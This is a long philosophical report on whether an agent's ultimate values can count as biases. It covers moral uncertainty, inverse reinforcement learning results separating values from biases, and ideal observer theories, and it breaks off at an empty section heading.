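# Are an agent's ultimate values among its biases? Idealised agents, moral uncertainty and agreement on values

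## What would it mean for an ultimate value to be a bias?

An ultimate value is something an agent cares about for its own sake. Most people have several, such as their children's lives, fairness or their country. Some writers hold that an agent should regard even these as biases that it happens to have because of where it was born and who raised it. They conclude that it should stay uncertain about these values and aim at ones that others could share. But "bias" usually means a fault in how someone forms beliefs, and an ultimate value is not obviously a belief, so the claim needs clarifying before anyone can judge it.

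Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, draws the line between ends and means in the language of decision theory. Someone wants to give her sister penicillin because it will probably cure the sister's pneumonia. If she learned that penicillin would kill her sister, she would fight to keep it away from her. Her wish that her sister live does not hang on any further effect in this way. In the model, a utility function U attaches a number to each outcome O (1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies), and a separate function gives the probability P(O|A) of each outcome if the agent takes action A. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

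EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O|A), summed over all outcomes.

With a 90% chance of survival on penicillin and 30% without it, the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3, and she gives the drug. Ultimate values belong to U. New information changes P, and with it everything the agent wants as a means, but it leaves U where it was. This is why a biased ultimate value is a puzzling idea: the usual cures for bias, better evidence and better reasoning, work on P. (Real people keep no such tidy ledger, as Yudkowsky concedes, and often cannot tell which of their wants are ultimate.)

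### Bias and its standard

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) takes objectionable biases to be systematic departures from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased referee departs from the norm that he should favour neither team, whereas a referee who errs at random is bad at the job but not biased. In a looser sense that implies no criticism, a biased coin departs from the pattern of a fair one. To understand the claim that something is biased, we therefore need to know which standard it is being compared with.

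Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a rival account that builds no standard into the word "bias". On this account, a bias is whatever leads a mind to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is a bias in this sense, but there is nothing wrong with it. Without some such assumption, the system could not tell a bump from a dent in a shaded picture. One could call every ultimate value a bias in this neutral sense, because it inclines the agent to one option where the facts alone would not. But this would be true of everybody's values and would give nobody a reason to distrust them. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a neutral sense, while Kelly, replying in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every such use is a misuse. Whoever is right, advice to distrust one's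 values needs the critical sense of "bias", which is how this report uses the word from here on.

Systematic departure may still not be enough for bias. People who always mispronounce the same word, or always make the same slip in long division, are not biased in any ordinary sense. A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a basketball referee who keeps calling the same wrong foul, equally often against both teams. He is incompetent, but his mistakes favour neither team. Kelly defends his account by saying that he is sharpening the concept and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. Even so, the referee example suggests that a value could be wrong without being a bias.

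### Ana and Ben

An idealised agent is an agent imagined with full information and no errors of reasoning (some accounts add further improvements). Ana and Ben are two such agents from the same country. They can help either 10 compatriots or 20 foreigners, and each person they help gains the same amount. Ana gives a benefit to a compatriot three times the weight of a benefit to a foreigner, so she compares 30 with 20 and helps the compatriots. Ben weights everyone equally, so he compares 10 with 20 and helps the foreigners. Ana would also help the foreigners if her weight on compatriots fell below 2, even if it stayed above Ben's weight of 1.

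Ana and Ben don't disagree about any ordinary fact. Ana knows that foreigners suffer just as much. She expects nothing back from her compatriots, and the weight she gives them is not a rule of thumb about where aid works best. If it were, it would be a means, and new information could remove it. Such people seem to exist outside thought experiments. *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes isolationists who reject foreign aid as a basic principle, not because they think foreign countries would waste the money. The essay's title expresses doubt that such differences go very deep, but Ana and Ben's difference is deep by stipulation.

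Ana and Ben have full information about the ordinary facts, but the example leaves open whether there are also moral facts and whether either of them knows those. This matters because moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable that would remain even for someone who knew all the ordinary facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows everything relevant about what the money could do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. Ana could be in the same position. The philosopher Luca Zanetti thinks moral uncertainty plausibly comes from missing information, poor understanding or cognitive limits. If so, an idealised agent might have no moral uncertainty, unless it doesn't know the moral truth.

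### Is Ana biased?

Ana's own other values are the least controversial standard to hold her to. *Terminal Bias* (2012), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, discusses a similar case, in which a person feels responsible, as a citizen, for what the United States does but not for people being tortured in Syria. The post classes this feeling as a bias and eventually settles on the test that a "value" is a bias to the extent that it sabotages the rest of what the agent cares about. By this test, risk aversion is a bias and love is not. A commenter objected that they had made career sacrifices for love and did not regret them. If every such sacrifice counts as sabotage, every value is a bias and the claim is trivial. The post's author replied that love merely uses up resources, whereas risk aversion damages the ability to allocate them. That distinction is reasonable, but it helps Ana, because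 she allocates her resources without waste and just has a different target from Ben.

If Ana also cared deeply that all human beings count equally, her values would conflict, and there would be some basis for calling one of them a bias. But the conflict would not show which one. The philosopher Agnes Callard makes this point in *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the economist Robin Hanson. A love of buying dresses can clash with a wish for space in the bedroom, and she can't tell from the clash alone which should give way. Ana, however, has no second value that conflicts with the first. An agent's ultimate values also could not all be biases by this standard at once, because there would be nothing left for them to depart from.

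Suppose the standard is what the agent would value after idealisation. For an ordinary person, saying "my ultimate value is a bias" then means predicting that the value would fade with more knowledge and clearer thought. The LessWrong post *Value uncertainty* discusses such doubts about how a person's values would change with new facts and experiences. *Goal completion*, which concerns how an AI system might work out what people want, uses a related notion of prejudice as a preference that a person would not agree with if they noticed it. Ana has noticed her ultimate value, and she already has the information and the faultless reasoning, so by this standard the claim is false of her.

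It could become true only if more steps were added to the idealisation procedure, the list of changes that turns an actual agent into an idealised one. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical in which people test themselves for biases by simulating life as someone born with another gender or ethnicity, or into a different family. After a simulated childhood abroad, Ana might come back with a weight of 1, or she might favour the other country 3 to 1. Whether either result would reveal a bias depends on why the simulation belongs on the list. This matters for idealising subjectivism, the view that what is valuable for an agent is what an idealised version of it would value.

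The impartial weights are 1 to 1 and Ana's are 3 to 1, so she is biased from an impartial standpoint. But this only repeats that she is partial. To turn it into a criticism, Ben has to say why she should answer to that standpoint. The principle that one should treat like cases alike does not settle this. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, the principle concerns relevantly similar cases: a team that hires the better players treats players differently and is not biased. Ana thinks that shared citizenship is relevant, and she treats each compatriot like every other. Kelly himself, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, argues that morality can require bias. A parent who gave her own child no more care than a stranger's would seem callous, whereas a lifeguard owes every swimmer the same attention. Ana and Ben disagree, roughly, about whether a citizen is more like the parent or the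 lifeguard.

A standpoint can be shared without being impartial, though people confuse the two. In a country where everyone else agrees with Ana, the shared weight is 3 and Ben departs from it. *The need for convergence on an ethical theory*, another forum essay, argues that society should converge on a single ethical theory and not merely compromise. Convergence on Ana's weight would be convergence too, so the essay's aim does not by itself count against her. Perry Metzger, commenting at Econlib (2007), complained that Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* was really about "replacing your biases with biases I (Robin) prefer". Whether or not that was fair to the blog, it is the right worry about anyone who calls a value biased without stating the standard.

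That leaves moral truth, the closest counterpart to the standard people apply to beliefs. An argument for overcoming bias on Econlib defines errors in belief as deviations from truth. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If realism is right and the true weight is 1, Ana is biased in the full sense, despite all her information and logic. If citizens owe each other three times as much, Ben is the biased one. If the true weight is 1.5, both have the wrong weight, though Ben makes the right choice, since 15 is less than 20. The claim that an ultimate value is a bias has the most substance under this standard, but it is also the hardest to check.

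Moral anti-realism denies moral realism. *Why I Don’t Account for Moral Uncertainty* gives a simple version, in which two people who disagree about whether bribery is wrong are neither correct nor incorrect, but have different moral preferences. On that view, Ana has no moral truth to depart from, so anyone who still wants to call her biased must use one of the other standards.

Even a realist may want a word other than "bias" for a wrong value. Caplan (2007), in *What's Worth Overcoming?*, defines a bias as an identifiable tendency to make certain kinds of error, and he distinguishes wrong values from false beliefs as sources of wrong action. He would like people to move away from patriotism, but he lists that as a change of values. He observes that the Nazis would have done less wrong if they had held badly biased beliefs about how to commit mass murder, so curing biased beliefs can make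 matters worse when the values are bad. A commenter on *Terminal Bias* draws a similar line by saying that values concern outcomes and biases concern cognitive processes. On this usage, Ana may be wrong but cannot be biased. That seems too strict in her case. Unlike the basketball referee's fouls, her weighting is systematic and favours somebody, so "bias" is a fair description if it departs from moral truth. "Mistake" would be an adequate word for the error of a man who cares too much about symmetrical lawns.

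Ana won't find out through introspection which of these descriptions fits. Johnson reports Kelly's explanation of the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to find themselves less biased than others. On this account, people check their judgements against their own norms, and the two naturally agree. Ana and Ben would therefore each find their own judgements unbiased.

### What the advice asks for

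"Treat your ultimate values as biases" could ask Ana to adopt a belief, a motive or a policy towards other people.

Read as a belief, the claim that Ana's ultimate values may be biases means that they may be false. Ana would hold a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in her own weighting, perhaps 0.6, with 0.4 on Ben's. MacAskill and colleagues model agents this way, with credences spread over moral theories, and argue that people ought to be at least reasonably unsure of their moral views, but they ask how to act under that uncertainty, not whether the views are biases. The belief makes sense only if something could make a weighting correct. Callard, in the Minds Almost Meeting conversation, agrees that to doubt something is to doubt whether it is true. But she takes a value to be a bundle of dispositions to believe that the thing is valuable, to desire it, and to feel loss or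 anger over it. Only the belief can be doubted, so she concludes that nobody can straightforwardly doubt a value.

In Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson argues that people fill their heads hastily, from parents, films and whatever else is around, and so should be open to exchanging almost anything they find there, including values. When Callard pressed him on the word "doubt", he gave it up and said he meant whether you want to keep a value or swap it for another. Wanting to swap a value is a motive, and someone can have it without doubting the value. Callard wants to stay up late and wishes she didn't, but she has no doubt about wanting to. Ana, on the other hand, might have the doubt without the motive, putting a probability of only 0.4 on her weighting while remaining as attached to her compatriots as ever.

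Callard objects that any standard for the exchange is itself a value the agent isn't questioning, so the process never reaches whatever matters most. Hanson replies that people also test some beliefs while holding others fixed, and that this isn't incoherent. He seems right. But the standards he offers are consistency across similar choices and recoil from a value's consequences, and neither helps much with Ana, who is consistent and has already looked at the consequences.

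As a policy towards others, the advice is that Ana should not press her values on people who do not share them. If she and Ben control a joint fund, she might agree to take turns, or to let somebody else decide. She can do this without doubting her weighting or being ready to give it up, just as a judge can keep her religion out of her rulings without doubting it. By Ana's count, each decision that goes Ben's way loses 10 (30 less 20). By Ben's count, each decision that goes Ana's way also loses 10, but the example does not establish that the two losses are equal.

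## Can an agent's values be told apart from its biases by observing it?

In the example of Ana and Ben, the extra weight Ana gives to compatriots is an ultimate value by stipulation. Someone who only watched her give money away couldn't be sure of that. She might care about everyone equally but have a bias towards whatever is near, which distorts her choices. Anyone who hopes to correct people's biases without changing their values has to tell these two cases apart, as does anyone working on value learning, the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from evidence.

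### Moths, professors and trolleys

PhilGoetz argued on LessWrong in 2010 that no principled line separates values from biases. He thinks brains don't divide into a list of values and separate machinery for working out how to satisfy them. If they did, a bias would be a fault in the machinery, and an observer could in principle recover the values and discard the faults. Suppose that a moth steers by keeping a constant angle to the moon (a controversial hypothesis, as he notes). Near a lamp, the same rule sends it round in circles. That flight path fits three descriptions: the moth wants to keep the light at that angle and is getting what it wants, it mistakes the lamp for the moon, or it has a reflex and neither wants nor believes anything.

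PhilGoetz's human example is an "allegedly true" story about a psychology professor who paced as he lectured. His students agreed to look interested whenever he moved to the left side of the room and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving whole lectures from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. He might have a bias towards the left, or a preference for attentive students, or a preference that becomes a bias next semester if he keeps standing there. PhilGoetz thinks there is no right answer, which seems a little hasty. If next semester's class looked interested on the right and the professor drifted right, that would show the corner had been a means to attention. But it still wouldn't show whether he values attention or has a weakness for it.

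One might hope to settle such cases by asking what a trait is for. PhilGoetz distinguishes a trait's evolved purpose from the preference that the organism actually feels, and finds that people side with one or the other as it suits them. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but most people don't think that a couple using contraception is making a mistake. Here the felt preference counts as the value. A taste for fat, sugar and salt evolved because it led to good nutrition, and here many people side with the evolved purpose and call the taste a flaw. Neither rule works well everywhere. Always siding with evolved purposes condemns contraception. Always siding with felt preferences means that nobody's present tastes could ever need correcting: if people fear anything that looks and moves like a snake, then even friendly robotic snakes have to go. (Whether an evolved origin discredits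 a value is a separate matter.)

A commenter replied that one can accept the taste for fat as a genuine preference and let the preference for health outweigh it. This is a good reply to the example, because a value doesn't become a bias when another value outweighs it. But it depends on already counting both preferences as values, and PhilGoetz was asking how anyone could know whether they are.

PhilGoetz argued this further in *Human errors, human values* (2011), which starts from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a fat man in front of it, which will kill him. Two computer scientists had devised a logic that a computer could use to justify not pushing him. PhilGoetz thought this crippled a reasoning system with human irrationality, while the computer scientists thought the refusal expressed a moral value, the principle of double effect. Roughly,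 this principle holds that it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect of saving others, but not as the means of saving them.

The post also compares punishment with sex. Most of PhilGoetz's readers had agreed that wanting to punish criminals is an error if a painless and cheaper method would prevent the crime, since preventing crime is probably why people evolved to want punishment. By that reasoning, wanting sex would be an error for anyone who could reproduce more efficiently another way. He concludes that there is no point trying to build human values into AI until someone has a general procedure for telling values from errors. He suggests that people would first have to agree that only utilitarian ethics is valid. Such agreement might settle the trolley case, but only by making a disputed value the standard.

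### The reply from symmetry

A commenter on *Human errors, human values* proposed that when people react differently to two exactly analogous situations, the difference is an error, and they should pick one of the reactions and apply it to both. Someone who would push a man in front of a trolley but not in front of a subway car makes this error. The commenter also appealed to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people design a society as if they might turn out to be anybody in it.

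The verdict on the subway car is easy to accept because nobody thinks that the type of vehicle matters. This is already a value judgement, but it's so uncontroversial that it's easy to miss. Other analogies depend on more disputed judgements. In another version of the trolley problem, flipping a switch diverts the trolley from five people to one. Utilitarians treat this as analogous to pushing the man, since one person dies and five live either way. People who accept double effect think the two cases differ in the respect that matters. The commenter acknowledges this, describing the procedure as "choosing a priority order among various symmetries" and intuitions.

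That order matters a lot in Ana's case. Suppose the 10 people Ana would help swap citizenships with the 20 she wouldn't, while she keeps hers. Ben still helps the same 20 people. Ana now switches to helping them too, although nobody's needs have changed, so by this symmetry she is making an error. But if Ana changes citizenship as well, she goes back to helping the 10, who are her compatriots again. She thinks that citizens of either country should put their own compatriots first, and this rule treats the two countries alike. The veil of ignorance doesn't settle whether she is making an error. Someone who might be any of the 30 people has a 2 in 3 chance of being a foreigner, and would want Ana to help the foreigners. But Ana can answer that the veil hides citizenship, which she thinks is relevant.

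So "relevantly identical" does assume a value, but the value may be one of the agent's own. If Ana agreed that the type of vehicle is irrelevant and still reacted differently to subway cars, she would be violating a standard she accepts. An observer who already knows some of an agent's values can use symmetry to find such errors, but has to learn those first values in some other way.

### Planners and rewards

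Behaviour alone won't reveal them either, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine learning methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The usual methods assume that the agent acts optimally, apart from random slips. People also err systematically, so Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and divide the agent into two parts:

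- A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. It represents what the agent values.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases.

A planner p and a reward function R fit an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in this set-up already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Even so, for any reward function there is a planner that fits, because one possible planner produces π no matter which reward function it receives.

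Ana's policy makes this concrete. Faced with c compatriots and f foreigners, she helps the compatriots if 3c is greater than f, and otherwise helps the foreigners. At least four readings fit, shown here for her choice between 10 compatriots and 20 foreigners:

| Reading | Reward for helping the compatriots | Reward for helping the foreigners | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 30 | 20 | Picks the higher reward |
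| Pull towards what is near | 10 | 20 | Triples the reward of the nearer option, then picks the higher |
| Perversity | −30 | −20 | Picks the lower reward |
| Rote | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and applies the rule "compatriots if 3c is greater than f" |

She helps the compatriots on all four readings, which also agree for every other number of people. The perverse reading is one case of a general construction. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. A perfectly rational agent who wants R therefore behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational agent who wants the opposite.

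More observation could show what the extra weight in Ana's choices attaches to and how large it is, but not whether it belongs to her values or to her planner. If "near" meant physical distance, an observer could offer her a choice between compatriots living abroad and foreigners living next door. She would favour the compatriots, which would rule out a pull towards physical nearness but not a pull towards fellow citizens. By varying the numbers, the observer could also find that her weight on compatriots is 3, since with 10 compatriots at stake she switches to the foreigners once there are 30 foreigners.

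The difference matters in practice. Call the woman in the second row Clara. She values everyone equally, but the pull leads her to make the same choices about aid as Ana. An assistant that took over their giving should help the compatriots on Ana's behalf and the foreigners on Clara's. If it mixed the two up, each would lose 10 by her own count. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

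### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory, the usual advice when many fit the same data, does not rule out implausible readings of an agent, even though the perverse reading of Ana looks contrived. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it (its Kolmogorov complexity). First, applying a planner p to a reward function R is one short operation, and it yields the policy whenever the pair fits, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Second, a very short program can turn the policy into fitting pairs that nobody would believe. One pairs the rote planner with a reward of 0 for everything. Another pairs a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. On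 this reading the agent wants what it does at every moment, so it never makes a mistake. The negative of that pair also fits. All three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

Simplicity can't separate a sensible reading from its negative either, since adding two minus signs makes the program barely longer. It also doesn't seem to help with Ana and Clara, because both readings need an instruction to multiply by three, and it is hard to see why the program would be longer with that instruction in the reward function than in the planner.

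These results hold only for reasonable programming languages. One could rig a language so that the sensible reading had the code "0" and every alternative had an enormously long code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible reading is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strongly each bias affects the person. In one experiment on anchoring, the digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need thousands of such details. This argument is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because simplicity can't decide between R and −R if they are tied.

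Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra assumptions. The comparison could mislead, because whether Ana wants to favour compatriots may be an ordinary psychological fact that her behaviour doesn't reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent might help. A poker player holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand would beat, but her opponent is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that she will lose. Reading the procedure in her head would apparently show which is true, provided that its parts mean what they seem to mean.

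PhilGoetz goes further than the theorem by claiming that the brain contains no separate components for an investigator to find. He may be right about moths, but it would take neuroscience to settle how separate values and planning are in people. Neither the moth example nor the theorem shows that they are never separate.

### Experiments with biased agents

Before the theorem, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had tried building particular biases into the method in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their example is someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong. The paper's model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of its impatience. Such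 an agent may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

In the test, an agent walked around a small grid containing a vegetarian café and a chain of doughnut shops. It ate doughnuts on two of its three trips. On the other, it reached the café by a long detour that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, since the detour could be explained as avoiding temptation. A version of the model without impatience inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The researchers then showed the same trips to 50 people, of whom 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café.

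That is a weak majority, and the margin doesn't rule out an even split. Human opinion was also the only standard of comparison, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge by listing alternatives as a priority for further work. More importantly, they had decided in advance to treat impatience as part of the planner. Someone who thinks the agent simply values doughnuts more when they are close could put the discounting into the reward function and explain the same three trips.

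Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving through random 14-by-14 mazes, with a reward or penalty on seven squares in each maze. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident, and half also acted with random noise. A neural network used 8,000 demonstrations to infer how an agent planned and what its rewards were. The researchers then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

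The average was 67.0% when the network assumed a perfect planner and 79.7% when it assumed random slips. When the network learned the planner instead, the average rose to 89.5% if the researchers supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. With no true rewards, the average was 86.4% if the planner started close to optimal and then adjusted to the data, and 2.6% without that starting point.

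Yet the version that collapsed predicted behaviour better. In new mazes it predicted the perfect planner's moves 72.4% of the time, against 63.6% for the version that started near-optimal. This is consistent with the theorem, since a model can predict what an agent does well and still give a useless account of what it wants. The experiments simulated simple tasks without human subjects, so the percentages are weak evidence about people. Using a neural network to learn a bias also reduced the reward earned. For the perfect planner, an exact model earned 98.1%, against 86.9% for a network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

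An observer who knows an agent's bias can learn more about its preferences than if the agent were rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent choosing whether to risk falling into a hole for a reward. A rational agent avoids the hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which it prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows its preference.

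### Recent results

Even an observer who can assume that an agent is perfectly rational can't fully recover its values from its behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two reward functions can differ by a term that depends on the agent's situation and still produce the same behaviour. Economists face the same problem when they infer consumers' preferences from purchases. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and report that each handles the problem under its own assumptions.

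The methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Treating people as roughly rational presumably does little harm when they are choosing a road, but it is riskier for Clara, whose problem is a systematic error.

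How much an observer can learn about an agent's preferences also depends on what it assumes about how the agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out which films they like. If the observer assumes only that this person's average shortfall from their best choice shrinks to zero over time, it can learn which option they favour but has no guarantee of learning how much they like the others. It can recover the full set of preferences under the stronger assumption that the person's estimates of their own rewards converge on the truth and that they choose better options with higher probability, according to a specific formula.

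Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer can detect that a user misperceives results. For example, a user might play two slot machines that pay out 90% and 40% of the time, but register only 80% of wins as wins and mistake 20% of losses for wins. To this user the machines seem to pay out 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 44% of the time, so the user will play exactly like an unbiased person facing machines that really pay out at those rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess whether the user is biased or the machines really pay out at those rates.

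Intervening helps the observer detect some biases. Suppose the user has confirmation bias and discounts bad results from a machine they already trust. The observer can rig the machine to lose many times in a row. An unbiased user would give up on it, but the biased user keeps playing. The test can fail for a fixed bias, though. Someone who overlooks some wins but never mistakes a loss for a win will see the losing streak just as an unbiased person does.

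Biases of this kind concern what has happened, so they are closer to false beliefs than to values. If a person favours compatriots because she wrongly thinks that foreign aid never arrives, an intervention could expose her mistake. Ana has no such false belief, so a rigged result would not reveal one.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of the limit on passive records. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record of a person, however long, but the person prefers a different action in each. A procedure that uses only the record must give the same answers, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The paper lists three ways around this limit: reliable statements of preference, interventions,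 and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible.

### Who chooses the assumptions?

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, since they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Any method that separates values from biases needs such assumptions, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour.

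An observer who assumes perfect rationality will count Ana's weight as a value, but will also count Clara's, along with every other regular mistake that anyone makes. It is more reasonable to assume, as Shah and colleagues did, that the planner is close to optimal. This assumption excludes the perverse and rote readings, because those planners would do badly with most reward functions. It still allows both Ana's reading and Clara's, since giving triple weight to whatever is near is an error that a fairly sensible person might make.

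A researcher could list in advance which tendencies count as biases, as Evans and colleagues did for impatience. But if the list includes partiality towards compatriots, Ana counts as biased before anyone has observed her, and the researcher has in effect taken Ben's side.

It would be fairer to test Ana on tasks where the right answer isn't in dispute. One could ask her to estimate the sizes of crowds at home and abroad, and see whether she triples her estimates for the ones at home. If she did, this would be some evidence of a bias that distorts her reasoning generally. If she counted accurately, the value reading would look more plausible. The test works only if she reasons about aid as she does about crowds, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

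The remaining option is to let the agent choose, but a choice is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it as it does to giving aid. Offered a pill that would remove the extra weight on compatriots, Clara would take it and Ana would refuse. Most people surely have this difference in mind when they call Clara's weight a bias and Ana's a value. Yet Clara might take the pill because she values people equally, or because she has a weakness for looking impartial. To conclude that she values people equally, the observer has to assume that people's decisions about their own reasoning are more trustworthy than their ordinary decisions.

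That assumption is sensible, and it gives the agent more say than a researcher's list would. But it is incomplete, because people's reports about their values are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people report. If Ana would refuse the pill on Monday but accept it on Tuesday after a differently worded interview, the observer still has to decide which answer to count.

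## What values does an agent keep once it is fully idealised?

If Ana would refuse the pill on Monday but accept it on Tuesday, one natural suggestion is to count the answer she would give if she knew everything and reasoned without mistakes. Idealising subjectivism goes further and holds that whatever the idealised Ana would value is valuable for her because she would value it. A realist might also consult the idealised Ana, but only because she would be good at detecting values that exist whether or not she values them. Jason Kawall makes the same distinction for ideal observer theories, which judge everyone's acts by the reactions of an imaginary observer. On these theories, the observer's approval makes an act right rather than just indicating that it is.

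The idealised agent therefore needs to keep some values, and which ones it keeps depends on what the idealising procedure removes.

### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as by approving of it. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list the observer's six traits:

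- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts.
- It is omnipercipient, which means that it can picture and use all those facts at once.
- It is disinterested, so it doesn't favour any person or thing merely for being that particular one.
- It is dispassionate, so emotions don't sway it.
- It is consistent.
- It is normal in all other respects.

Firth leaves knowledge of moral facts off the list because including it would make the definition circular. He also couldn't limit the observer's knowledge to the morally relevant facts, since someone would first have to decide what morality is about. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe quotes Firth's remark that any plausible description of the observer will be "a partial description of God".

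It is hard to tell whether this observer would side with Ana or with Ben. The observer is disinterested, so it can't favour a country just because of which country it is. But Ana's rule that citizens everywhere should put their own compatriots first doesn't name a country, so the observer could still approve of it. More facts won't settle the matter, because Ana and Ben already agree on the facts. Consistency and calmness won't settle it either, because both of them are consistent and Ana can hold her rule as calmly as Ben holds his.

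The sixth trait is being "normal in all other respects", which Giubilini and Savulescu take to mean like an average human being. The first five traits don't give the observer any reactions, so its dislike of pain, its concern for children and everything else it is for or against come from normal human psychology. The observer therefore approves of Ana's choice if the average person gives compatriots triple weight, and of Ben's if the average weight is below 2. If normal people vary, two ideal observers could disagree about a case, and then no choice in that case would have the approval of all ideal observers. Ben-Moshe cites the philosopher Thomas Carson, who concludes that some moral questions would have an objectively correct answer and others wouldn't.

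Ben-Moshe defends a more modest observer, based on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator". People notice that those who judge them are often ignorant or have something to gain, so they imagine a bystander who is well informed and has no stake in the matter. At first this bystander applies their own society's standards, but it can outgrow them as people learn about outsiders and imagine their lives. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who later became an abolitionist and wrote about how misinformed the defenders of the slave trade were.

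Ben-Moshe warns that a spectator who judges by local standards keeps the biases in those standards, while one who steps back from every standard has no basis for judging. He proposes keeping the local standards but requiring them to take everyone's interests into account. He admits that this builds on a commitment to impartiality that people already have. Even a slaveholder, he argues, thinks that disputes among slaveholders call for an impartial judge. This is a plausible account of how someone like Newton might change. It is less clear what it would require of Ana, who already takes the foreigners' interests into account but gives each of them a third of the weight.

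### Idealising the agent herself

Other accounts start with Ana's own desires and try to improve them. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, with nobody there to praise or pressure them. A desire is rational if it would survive this process, and irrational if it would fade. If Ana favours her compatriots because she believes that foreigners cheat, the desire should weaken as she keeps recalling that they don't. But some desires may go so deep that no fact can change them. Brandt accepted that these count as rational, since they can't be corrected any further by facts and logic. A desire can therefore pass his test because it is hard to change, as well as because it is well founded.

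Peter Railton (1986) asks what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated, and a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual person because their needs differ. A Lonnie who knew everything would have no use for a guidebook, but the real one might. An informed Ana finds no mistake like Lonnie's behind her weight of 3, so she keeps it. Railton treats moral rightness separately, tying it to what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. Ben does better on that test, but only because it assumes equal counting from the start.

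David Lewis (1989) took valuing something to be wanting to want it. On his account, values are the things we would be disposed to value if we imagined them as fully as possible. If Ana refuses the pill because she wants to go on favouring her compatriots, she values favouring them in Lewis's sense. She might change her mind if she imagined it more fully, but Lewis didn't claim to know that everybody would end up with the same values.

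### The dilemma

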